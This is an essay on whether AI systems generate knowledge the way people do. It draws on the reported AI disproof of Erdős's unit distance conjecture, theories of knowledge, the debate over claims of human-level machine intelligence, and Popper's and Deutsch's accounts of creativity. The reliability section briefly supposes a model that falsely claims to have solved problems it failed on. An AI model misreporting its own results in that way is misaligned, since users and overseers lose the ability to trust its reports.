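# Do AI systems generate knowledge the way people do, and what follows if they do or do not?

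## What "generating knowledge the way people do" could mean

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Its makers usually train it further to answer questions, reason and act. For some years such models mostly restated what people already knew. In 2026 they began to answer questions that mathematicians had left open for decades, which made an old philosophical dispute matter more in practice. Mathematicians, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a model that does this generates knowledge the way people do. They use their opposing views to draw large conclusions about what models will be able to do next, whether models have motives or experiences, and how the law should treat them.

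One recent mathematical result is a good test case. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. Because c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and most experts believed him. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician, soon showed that δ can be 0.014. Even with so small a δ, these arrangements have more pairs than the grid once n is large enough, because δ stays fixed while c/log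 log n keeps shrinking.

The argument starts from Erdős's grid, whose points can represent the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems. It kept the size of the region fixed and let the number system itself grow. Sawin explains that the more natural approach, taking ever larger regions of a single system, only gives Erdős's old bound. The points in the model's construction form a lattice in many dimensions, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* compares the final arrangement to the lattice's flattened shadow on the page.

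OpenAI has since claimed bigger results, including part of a Millennium Prize problem, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company has not made that proof public. Outsiders have read the unit distance proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians check it, simplify it and each add a comment. They agree that it is correct and impressive, but they emphasize different things. Arul Shankar calls it a very "human" proof and credits the model with original, ingenious ideas. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, points to the model's superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery. Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to the field's leading journal without hesitation. Yet he was relieved to learn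 that the result was a disproof, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, though he does not say that this happened. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right human experts would have found the construction if they had worked on it for as long as they spent reading the model's version, but nobody had a reason to bring them together.

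Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on American mathematics, adds that the proof became knowledge only because there was a community trained to understand it. These people need not disagree about the proof itself, because they are answering different questions.

### Three claims that come apart

The results claim is that AI systems produce new knowledge, however they do it. The process claim is that they reach their results through processes like human thought. The knower claim is that an AI system itself knows things, meaning that it holds beliefs, has reasons for them and can revise them.

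Results produced without a human-like process are easy to find. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that mathematicians at Carnegie Mellon University solved an open problem with the help of SAT solvers and published the solution in April 2026. A SAT solver searches for a combination of true and false values that meets a list of conditions. Its output can settle a question for good, but hardly anyone would call the search human thinking or say that the solver knows the theorem.

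An AI system can also search the way a person does without producing anything new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. According to The Indian Express' *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*, Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation", since the model had only found existing literature. But a graduate student who realises that a forgotten paper answers her question adds nothing new either, and she may have thought hard to get there. The lack of novelty therefore doesn't rule out that the model's search closely resembled hers.

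Knowing something is different both from producing new knowledge and from working the way people do. A pupil who follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes knows the theorem but contributes nothing to mathematics. A dog can know by smell that a stranger has been in the room, while its owner would usually have to see the stranger or hear about the visit, so even a model that knows things need not know them the way we do. A process can also look like reasoning with no obvious knower behind it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a network that learned to trace chains of assignments in small programs (a is 5, b is a, c is b, so what is c?) by a procedure that works whatever the letters and numbers are. A person with a pencil does something similar, but it would be odd to say that the network believes anything about c.

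The results claim has its own weakness, because it can be hard to say whether a result is "new". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao on the range of cases. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data, and towards the other, it recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Even experts can find it hard to place a given proof on that range. Roman Sauer found one of his own favourite tricks in two of the proofs that OpenAI released in October, on problems that "could not be farther apart". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he nonetheless calls the solutions deeply creative, and he recalls the common wisdom that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they use repeatedly. A standard that disqualified results for reusing other people's techniques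 would also disqualify nearly all human mathematics.

### What counts as knowing

The traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief. Truth and justification are independent conditions, since a lucky guess can be true and a well-supported belief can be false. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that meeting all three conditions may not be enough. Suppose someone reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a decent reason for it, but she doesn't seem to know the time.

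Much then depends on what justifies a belief. Internalists think the believer must have access to the reasons for it. Hila (2024) takes this side in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, using mathematics as the main example. Someone who understands a proof can justify the theorem, but someone who takes it on trust relies on other people's justification. Alvin Goldman's reliabilism doesn't require this access. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that caused it, such as sight or memory, tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain why. On this view, knowledge is roughly true belief produced by a reliable process.

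Ernest Sosa keeps both standards, calling them animal knowledge and reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge is reliably getting things right. Reflective knowledge adds an awareness of why one's way of forming beliefs is reliable. A birdwatcher who identifies warblers by ear without knowing how she does it has animal knowledge. If she also understands which features of the song she relies on and which two species she tends to confuse, she has reflective knowledge as well.

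Each definition gives a different result for the unit distance proof. If knowledge is justified true belief, the difficulty is belief, because a proof doesn't show that anything inside the model functions as one. Such a state would have to stay the same when someone rewords the question, and guide what the model does next. Bloom did tell The Indian Express that the model could read papers and "understand them well enough to apply them in new ways", which sounds like the claim that the model is a knower.

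Reliabilism requires a track record, which one success does not provide. Wood points out that this result leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Reliability depends on how often a system's claimed solutions are correct, rather than on how many problems it solves. A system that solves one problem in a hundred and admits that it failed on the rest is a reliable source, but one that solves half and falsely claims to have solved the rest is not. Where a separate program checks every proof before anyone sees it, the reliability belongs to the model and the program together.

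Hila accepts that models have something like animal knowledge, but not the reflective kind. Hila argues partly that models only pass on information whose grounds people have already established. That now looks wrong, since a model's proof about points in the plane showed that Erdős was wrong, which nobody had established before. Hila also argues that models lack access to the conditions under which they learned, and so cannot tell why their own judgements deserve trust. A correct proof does not refute this second argument, and in this case people supplied the reflective check.

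Some accounts of knowledge don't require an individual knower. Park calls a proof a product and understanding a capacity, and locates that capacity in a trained community. Karl Popper thought that knowledge could exist in books and arguments apart from anyone's mind.

### The same way, at which level?

"The way people do" is also ambiguous. David Marr, a British neuroscientist, argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that one can describe any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

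Adding hours on a clock shows how the levels can vary independently. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Park recounts how researchers trained a small network on sums like this, examined how it worked, and found that it had turned addition into rotation around a circle. A child who works out fourteen and subtracts twelve solves the same problem by a different procedure, while a child who pushes the hand of a toy clock around does something closer to what the network does. So one child's procedure can be closer to a machine's than to another child's, even though both children have human brains and the machine runs on chips.

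The model and the mathematicians who tried before it all worked on Erdős's question, but a SAT solver could work on the same problem too. Their machinery is plainly different, though functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does, think this difference doesn't settle whether they generate knowledge the same way. The process claim is mostly about procedure, and whether the procedures are alike depends on how finely one compares them. Shankar read the text that the model wrote on its way to the proof. The model ran quickly through ideas from a wide range of mathematics, spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. That coarse description could also fit a human mathematician's notes.

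There are differences, though. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample himself. He had thought of letting the number system grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that takes up time and often fails. He suggests that models may have an edge with such approaches because they can explore them for longer without getting overwhelmed. Daniel Litt contrasts people, who tend to choose a few questions out of curiosity, with models, which are sent through whole lists of problems. Gowers cautions that a lot of further "actual thought" might lie behind each step of the written record.

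### How a current model is made and run

Training starts with pretraining. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before it. After "To be or not to", it should assign most of the probability to "be". An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. This process is repeated over a collection of text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting base model is good at continuing text in plausible ways but bad at following instructions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

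In reinforcement learning with checked answers, the model instead writes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and the algorithm changes the model's weights to make the choices that led to them more probable. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, described a method of this kind for its R1 model in 2025, in which the algorithm scores each attempt relative to the average for the same problem. The model doesn't need a written solution to imitate, so training can favour steps that no teacher demonstrated. OpenAI describes the unit distance model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one it trained specifically for mathematics. That description is consistent with this method but doesn't confirm that OpenAI used it.

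A model of this sort writes a chain of thought, the intermediate text before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use the text as a scratchpad to solve problems that need more sequential steps than a single pass through the network allows. But the text isn't a dependable record of how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether the written steps are valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right.

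Many systems also give the model tools, such as a search engine, a place to run code or a proof checker. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote a proof for one of the lesser Erdős problems in January 2026. A second AI system, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and repaired some minor errors. Developers can also run many copies of a model as agents, each of which acts, reads the outcome and acts again, while the copies divide the work or criticise one another's drafts. The number of agents and the amount of computing vary widely. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's October proofs each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that the company had used before.

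"The AI" that generated a result may be one model, a model plus a checker, or many copies of a model, and usually some people as well. In the unit distance case, according to Alon and colleagues, a single model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the exposition with the help of OpenAI's coding tool. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the original paper lists OpenAI as its author and no human co-author, although one person used the model and two others verified its answer.

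The common reply that a model only predicts the next word is about right as a description of pretraining. Park goes further and maintains that models "never stop predicting tokens", which is true of the form of the output, because a model that has been through every later stage of training still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities. In a base model, those probabilities estimate how human text would continue, but after reinforcement learning they also reflect which continuations led to answers that passed a check. The finished system may also contain a search engine and a proof checker, which don't predict anything.

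Millière and Buckner call the inference from "trained to predict tokens" to "cannot reason" the redescription fallacy. The inference ignores the training that follows token prediction, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Natural selection shaped the eye through its effects on reproduction, but a description of the eye must also include seeing. However, rejecting the inference does not show that models generate knowledge by a process like people's. Models that solve advanced mathematics can fail a reworded riddle about a kilogram of feathers, which suggests that some of their successes depend on having met similar wording before. Researchers have to vary the test or look inside the network to find out which successes do.

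## The case that models reason and know as people do

Some researchers think a model's successes are enough to show that it is intelligent, and that nobody has to look inside the network first. Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist make this case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a much-discussed comment article in *Nature*. They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, current large language models have it too.

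They begin by informally defining a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. It needs breadth, meaning abilities in areas as different as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They give no exact threshold for either and rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it even though it multiplies well. Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, writes that the system need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or surpass people. These exclusions seem fair, since a brilliant chemist who can't read music is still intelligent.

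The article sorts the evidence into three levels. The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The expert level covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. The article argues that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that this is enough. It appeared three months before the unit distance disproof, so its argument does not depend on that result.

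Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already made this claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They argued that models were general in their topics, tasks, media (text, images, sound) and languages, and in their ability to pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples. They emphasized this last ability. IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a language model would make a competent attempt at a task that a user described and no engineer had thought of. They compared the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but still the first general-purpose one. Those models made simple mistakes in arithmetic, so the claim was mostly about breadth, while Chen and colleagues could also argue for depth.

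They argue from performance to intelligence by inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees wet streets in the morning and concludes that it rained. In a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they point out that we infer other people's intelligence by talking to them and watching them solve problems, without looking inside their heads to verify that they understand. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. They see no good reason to demand more evidence of intelligence from a machine than from a stranger.

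### Their answers to objections

The article answers ten objections. One is that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it and so must fail on truly new problems. A model that settles a question open since 1946 counts against this objection. A more careful objection is that models only interpolate, filling gaps between their training examples, and never extrapolate beyond them. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one philosopher replies that this distinction means little for systems of this kind. If each example had only two measurements, a new example would often fall among the old ones. With thousands of measurements, almost every new example lies outside the old ones in some direction, so nearly everything the network does with new input counts as extrapolation.

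Critics also say that models have no internal picture of the physical world. Chen and colleagues answer that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. A system that can predict what happens to a candle under a glass jar, and what would happen if the jar had a hole in it, has at least a little of this ability. But this redefinition makes the requirement easier to meet, because a world model usually means something inside the system, and good predictions are only evidence that it exists.

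They answer the objection that intelligence needs a body by arguing that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. The alien is the better example, because Hawking had a body and had used it to learn about the world before he lost most of his movement. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, adds that people who think a body matters are often concerned with feedback, because an intelligent system may need to act on its surroundings and adapt to what happens. So a body might be important for acquiring intelligence, even if a system could keep its intelligence without one.

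Some critics object that models don't form goals of their own. Proponents compare models to an oracle that answers accurately but speaks only when asked a question. They argue that we would consider such an oracle intelligent, which seems right, although it would be unlike an ordinary person.

Models also need far more data than children do. One reply is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. They do play equally well, but most people would think the faster learner more gifted. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts an argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data, rather than intelligence. The reply works if intelligence means having skills, but if it means acquiring new skills efficiently, the chess example supports the objection.

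Models make false statements, but Chen and colleagues observe that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. This shows that error is compatible with intelligence, though it is weaker support for the claim that models know things. A philosophy professor can usually tell you which parts of her answer are shaky, and what Sosa calls reflective knowledge requires that kind of awareness.

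### What the Turing test measured

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this experiment with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* article.) In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human.

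The analysis covered 1,023 of these games. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions. They chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they weren't merely guessing.

The character was an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, leaves out apostrophes, keeps most replies under five words and doesn't know much about the world. Without these details, GPT-4.5's rate fell by 37 percentage points to 36%. The model had the same abilities in both conditions, so a difference in intelligence can't explain the drop. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12% of games. Those who took a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity were often right, so a model that displayed everything it knew would have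 done worse.

Jones and Bergen call this a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. They also argue that stylistic tricks can't fully explain the result, because in each game the model had to seem more human than an actual person. That is a reasonable point about conversation, but the case for general intelligence still has to rest mainly on evidence from the expert level, where sounding like a teenager doesn't help.

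### Hinton's argument about language

None of this shows that models work the way people do, and Chen and colleagues don't say they do. Johnson quotes Leon Bergen as saying that models learned about the world "through processes unlike human learning". Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's neural networks, goes further. According to R&D World, he told a conference that people understand language "in much the same way as these large language models".

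Hinton's argument goes back to a small network from 1985, which he introduced as a theory of how people learn the meanings of words. He trained it on facts about family trees. Given "Charlotte" and "mother", for example, it had to predict "Victoria", the name of Charlotte's mother. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, he says the trained network represented each person as a short list of numbers, some of which stood for the person's nationality, generation or branch of the family. The network learned these categories on its own because they helped it predict the missing name.

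Features like these make it possible to answer new questions. "Mother" points to someone one generation up, and the branch of the family narrows down who it can be. In *Learning distributed representations of concepts*, Hinton tested the network on questions linking people who had not appeared together in its training examples, so remembering which names went together would not have been enough. A traditional program could deduce that Victoria is James's wife from a stored rule, such as that a child's mother and father are married to each other, but Hinton's network had no such rules.

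Large language models do something similar with far more features. Hinton explains in WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that a model converts the word "cat" into a long list of numbers that captures a lot about the word, including which other things it resembles. Bare symbols carry no such information, so one can tell only whether two of them are the same. The features of the words in a sentence interact to predict the features of the next word, which is why Hinton denies that models are just autocomplete.

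Hinton argues that people also understand language by learning features, because researchers who explained language by symbolic rules "could never make it work", whereas networks that learn features do work. This is some evidence, since a theory of human language ought to describe something that can produce language. But people may not use the method that engineers got to work first. They may use a third method, or combine features with rules. A commenter on Leiter Reports likens the tests of AI to firing a projectile from a cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The same worry applies to Hinton's inference, because networks could produce language like ours by a different method. Even if Hinton is right about how people understand a sentence, they might do something different when they spend a month on a proof. His view does have the advantage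 of describing an inner procedure, so researchers can test it by looking for the same features and interactions in people.

### The argument in numbered premises

Both lines of argument rely on functionalism, which defines a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, thirst is whatever state is caused by a lack of water and makes a creature want a drink and look for one. A creature made of silicon could be thirsty if it had a state with those causes and effects. Chen and colleagues call intelligence "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig similarly deny that a system must be built in a certain way to count as intelligent, and think that passing a good enough test should be sufficient.

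One can set out the case as follows.

1. General intelligence is having a wide enough range of cognitive abilities at a high enough level, with people as the standard for "enough".
2. It is a functional property, so a system can have it without having a human brain.
3. Behaviour is good evidence of general intelligence in people, and the same behaviour is equally good evidence in a machine.
4. Current models perform well enough, in enough areas, to meet the standard.
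5. General intelligence explains this performance better than memorised answers or superficial tricks do.
6. Therefore, current models have general intelligence.
7. When a model and a person have the same ability, they exercise it by similar procedures.
8. Therefore, models reason as people do.

The results claim depends on very little of this argument. Mathematicians can check a proof without deciding whether its source is intelligent, so only premise 4, about performance, supports it. That support is partial, because the people who set an olympiad problem already know the answer. Evidence that AI systems produce new knowledge has to come from cases like the unit distance disproof.

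The process claim depends on premise 7, that similar abilities involve similar procedures, which no earlier premise implies. The functionalist premise even counts against it, since the *Nature* article uses that premise to classify very different systems as intelligent. Johnson reports that its authors speak of an "alien" intelligence. Hinton makes a claim like premise 7, but only about language.

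To argue that models are knowers, one would also have to show that having these abilities involves having beliefs and reasons for them, and to identify the knower. A commenter on Leiter Reports asks what "it" refers to when we ask whether it is intelligent, since each model or each conversation could count as a separate thing.

### Replies that reject functionalism

In his blog post *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) takes intelligence to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He argues that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings, so further training can only make their imitation of intelligence more convincing. He compares them to stage magicians. We know that even a baffling trick isn't real magic because we know what sort of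 methods magicians use.

We know far less about what real intelligence requires than about what sleight of hand can't do, which weakens this comparison. Neurons also respond to electrical and chemical signals rather than to meanings, yet people understand things. Feser can answer this because he defends the view, in *Immortal Souls*, that the human intellect is not wholly physical. But then the dispute is about minds in general, and no discovery about models would settle it. Feser's objection will not convince a functionalist that the *Nature* argument is mistaken.

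Feser also argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just the tasks that require intelligence. The authors can avoid this by naming the tasks, as they partly do. He thinks, too, that their definition can't distinguish intelligence from mimicry, just as "yellow metal" can't distinguish gold from pyrite. However, further tests expose pyrite, which is much lighter than gold and breaks under a hammer. Feser offers no comparable test for models. He mentions that unusual uses of words can trip them up, but adds that more data might fix this without producing any understanding.

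A similar disagreement underlies part of *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026). Salvaggio allows that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but thinks that saying it knows the law is a further inference. A functionalist could agree and still think the inference is a good one. Salvaggio finds the distinction less useful for programming, where a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

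### Replies that damage the argument

Salvaggio's stronger argument is that citing a model's thoughtful-looking text as evidence of thought is circular, because developers optimise the model to produce text that looks like the work of a thoughtful person. Functionalists should take this seriously because it offers a rival explanation of the evidence, which weakens premise 5, that general intelligence is the best explanation. It weakens the evidence from conversation most, and the evidence from a correct proof of an open problem much less, because text that merely resembles a proof will usually contain a mistake that an expert can find.

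Salvaggio also describes functionalism as the assumption that anything that consistently behaves as if it is intelligent is intelligent. That is closer to behaviourism, since functionalists also care about how a system's inner states interact. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the comments on Daily Nous, shows why the difference matters by imagining a look-up table with a good reply for every possible typed exchange. It would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. A functionalist can agree, because the table only finds an entry and copies it out.

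The example refutes any definition of intelligence that mentions only behaviour, including the one Chen and colleagues begin with. It is a weaker objection to their inference, because such a table would be larger than the visible universe and so can't explain a real model's answers. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because once we accept that an unintelligent system could behave well, it is an open question how small one could be. He is right about that, but he also says that language models are small, unintelligent systems of this kind, which assumes what he needs to show.

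Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects to treating people and models as two similar black boxes. Vannacci argues that we can explain models' intelligent behaviour by their training to predict tokens, while we have no such alternative explanation for people's. The letter concludes that we should call a system intelligent only if its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does. This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists could one day explain everything a person does by the activity of her neurons, we wouldn't conclude that she had never been intelligent. The argument also comes close to the redescription fallacy.

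A weaker version of Vannacci's point still holds. When we judge that another person is intelligent, we rely on her behaviour and on our knowledge that she has a brain like ours and grew up much as we did. Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been making imitation apples. So the same behaviour can be weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, which contradicts premise 3. Treating the evidence as weaker isn't a bias against machines, and we can make up for the weakness by examining the machine more closely.

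*Turing cycles*, a blog post from February 2026, questions whether human-level intelligence is a single thing. It describes such intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in Chen and colleagues' title may be yes in one sense and no in another. This objection is compatible with functionalism, since each ability could be a functional one. The post also points out that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term that brings to mind superintelligence and science-fiction robots.

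It also affects how much we can infer from a test result. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is part of why we can infer a person's general competence from a few exams. The psychologist Charles Spearman called the factor behind this pattern *g*, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to this work. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warned in 2023 that inferring general competence from tests is less safe for models, because developers often tune them narrowly to the types of question on the test. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, likewise complains that claims like the one in *Nature* confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. An olympiad medal is good evidence that a model can do mathematics, but it is weaker evidence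 of common sense in a model than in a teenager.

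## The case that people create explanations and models do not

Some critics of AI believe that people can find their own questions and think of ideas that aren't already written down, and that models can't. Scientists have to do both, while an olympiad medallist answers questions that someone else has written. The critics' case draws heavily on Karl Popper, the Austrian-British philosopher of science, who thought that people learn by guessing and then correcting their guesses.

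### Problems, guesses and criticism

On Popper's account, an inquiry starts from a problem, often a clash between what people expect and what they find. They guess at a solution, criticise it by argument or experiment, and drop it if it fails. A guess that survives raises new problems. In 1859, for example, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity allowed. He guessed that an unseen planet was pulling on Mercury. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the drift with a new theory, general relativity, in which mass curves space and time. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so physicists now have a new problem, quantum gravity.

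Popper denied that scientists get their theories by induction, the inference from observed cases to a general rule. Even after a million white swans, a single black one would refute the claim that all swans are white. So observations can eliminate wrong guesses, but they don't supply the right one. For example, nobody could have derived the idea of curved space from a table of Mercury's positions.

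David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, writes in his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks" that he had seen calendars on thousands of days on which the year began with 19, yet he wasn't surprised when it began with 20. Some readers in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought this example was unfair to induction. One argued that a program with access to every year from 1900 to 1999 could work out how the digits carry, and so treat 2000 as a likely next step. Another reader answered that more data doesn't help when the underlying process changes, so looking at the calendar every second instead of every day would not prepare you any better for the new century.

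In any case, the example doesn't show a difference between people and language models. Text from before 2000 often mentions the year 2000, so a model trained on it would have predicted the change too.

A bigger gap in Popper's account is that it doesn't explain where the guesses come from. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post on Deutsch's essay, points out that a very large and perhaps infinite number of hypotheses fit any set of facts, so a follower of Popper still has to say which ones to consider. The post suggests that people recognise the promising ones. If they learn to do that from experience, then guessing relies on something like induction, and a model might also learn to do it by training on a huge body of text.

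### People as universal explainers

Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) extends Popper's account of science to an account of what people are. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary. A Greek myth explains winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly visit to the underworld, but another goddess with another reason to travel would do just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because it also explains why Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

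Deutsch is sure that engineers could build a universal explainer. The laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain, if it has enough time and memory. So there must be some program for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think as people do. But in the Oxford Martin School's (2012) shortened version of "Creative Blocks", he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He thinks creativity is a program that nobody yet knows how to write. People have this program and chimpanzees don't, although their DNA differs very little, so he finds it plausible that researchers are missing a single idea.

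He argues that programmers can't write a program that creates explanations by their usual method, which is to specify the right output and then write code that produces it. This method works for converting temperatures. But suppose you want a program to explain dark matter, the unseen mass whose gravity helps hold galaxies together. If you specify the task by listing acceptable explanations, you have already done the work you wanted the program to do.

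The argument fails wherever it is easier to recognise a solution than to find one. Nobody at OpenAI could have listed the acceptable answers to Erdős's unit distance problem, but mathematicians knew what a correct proof would have to do and could check one. One of the LessWrong readers similarly replies that a program could generate hypotheses about dark matter and compare them with existing data. This reply is weaker because many bad explanations would also fit the data. Deutsch agrees with Popper that there is no criterion of truth for explanations. No existing program checks explanations the way Lean checks proofs.

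Deutsch (2019) makes a related complaint about fixed goals in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. Chess programs have improved since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 by confining their search ever more narrowly to moves that lead towards winning. A person can also play for the most interesting position, lose on purpose or invent a new game. Deutsch accepts that pursuing understanding is a kind of search, but thinks people revise what they are searching for as they go. He concludes that AGI developers will have to give up setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it, which is how reinforcement learning with checked answers works.

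*Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, by Deutsch and Siskin, records a talk Deutsch gave to a Cambridge audience. It sums this up by saying that AI, considered as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI. On this view, better AI brings AGI no closer. The chess example fits a chess engine better than a language model, which can play to lose or propose the rules of a new game if a user asks. But Deutsch considers it crucial that the user has to ask.

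### Why a universal explainer would be a person

Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations makes someone a person, so a program that had it would be a person too. Taking away its computer could be murder. If someone copied it, we would have to decide whether the copies get one vote or many. Training it with rewards and punishments would be a kind of brainwashing.

In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that a creative machine would want freedom. He argued that what a system wants is independent of how clever it is, so a machine could look for new medicines forever without minding that it was a slave. Deutsch answered that a creative system can't also be obedient. Someone in 1900 who wanted unlimited electricity, he said, couldn't have known that the answer involved uranium, and a machine unable to think about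 uranium couldn't have found it.

Pinker granted that the machine's knowledge should have no limits, but asked why its goals had to be unlimited too. Deutsch replied that a creative system has to choose between conflicting aims, such as pursuing steam power or solar power, and that choosing requires values it can change. This shows that the machine must be able to revise its priorities, but not that it must be able to abandon its main purpose. A medical researcher can change her mind about every method she uses and never stop wanting to cure the disease. Pinker's argument is stronger here, so a creative machine might not be a person in Deutsch's sense. This doesn't affect Deutsch's claim that today's models aren't creative.

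### Prediction from data and reasoning from theory

Felin and Holweg reach a similar conclusion in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), but they start from business strategy, where people often have to decide before there is much evidence. They say that a language model learns which words tend to occur together and then finds new ways to say what people have already said, a process they call "translation generalized". People, they argue, form theories about cause and effect and act on them. Felin and Holweg see this even in small children, who learn to say new things after hearing far less language than a model needs.

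They imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything published by then. A user asks it about Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun. Nearly all the astronomy in its training text puts the Earth at the centre, so they expect the model to call Galileo deluded. They think it would be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, an eminent astronomer whose astrological writings were popular.

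This argument assumes that a model gives whichever answer is most common in its training text. But a model that predicts text well also has to predict how arguments continue, including arguments for minority views. The unit distance problem is a real case in which the literature favoured Erdős's conjecture and a model still refuted it. Reinforcement learning is one way this can happen, because it can reward a correct answer that hardly anyone has written down.

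Felin and Holweg also cite research in which models got worse when trained on their own output. This happens when developers train on the output indiscriminately. Reinforcement learning with checked answers is selective because the checker eliminates errors, a difference Popper would have recognised.

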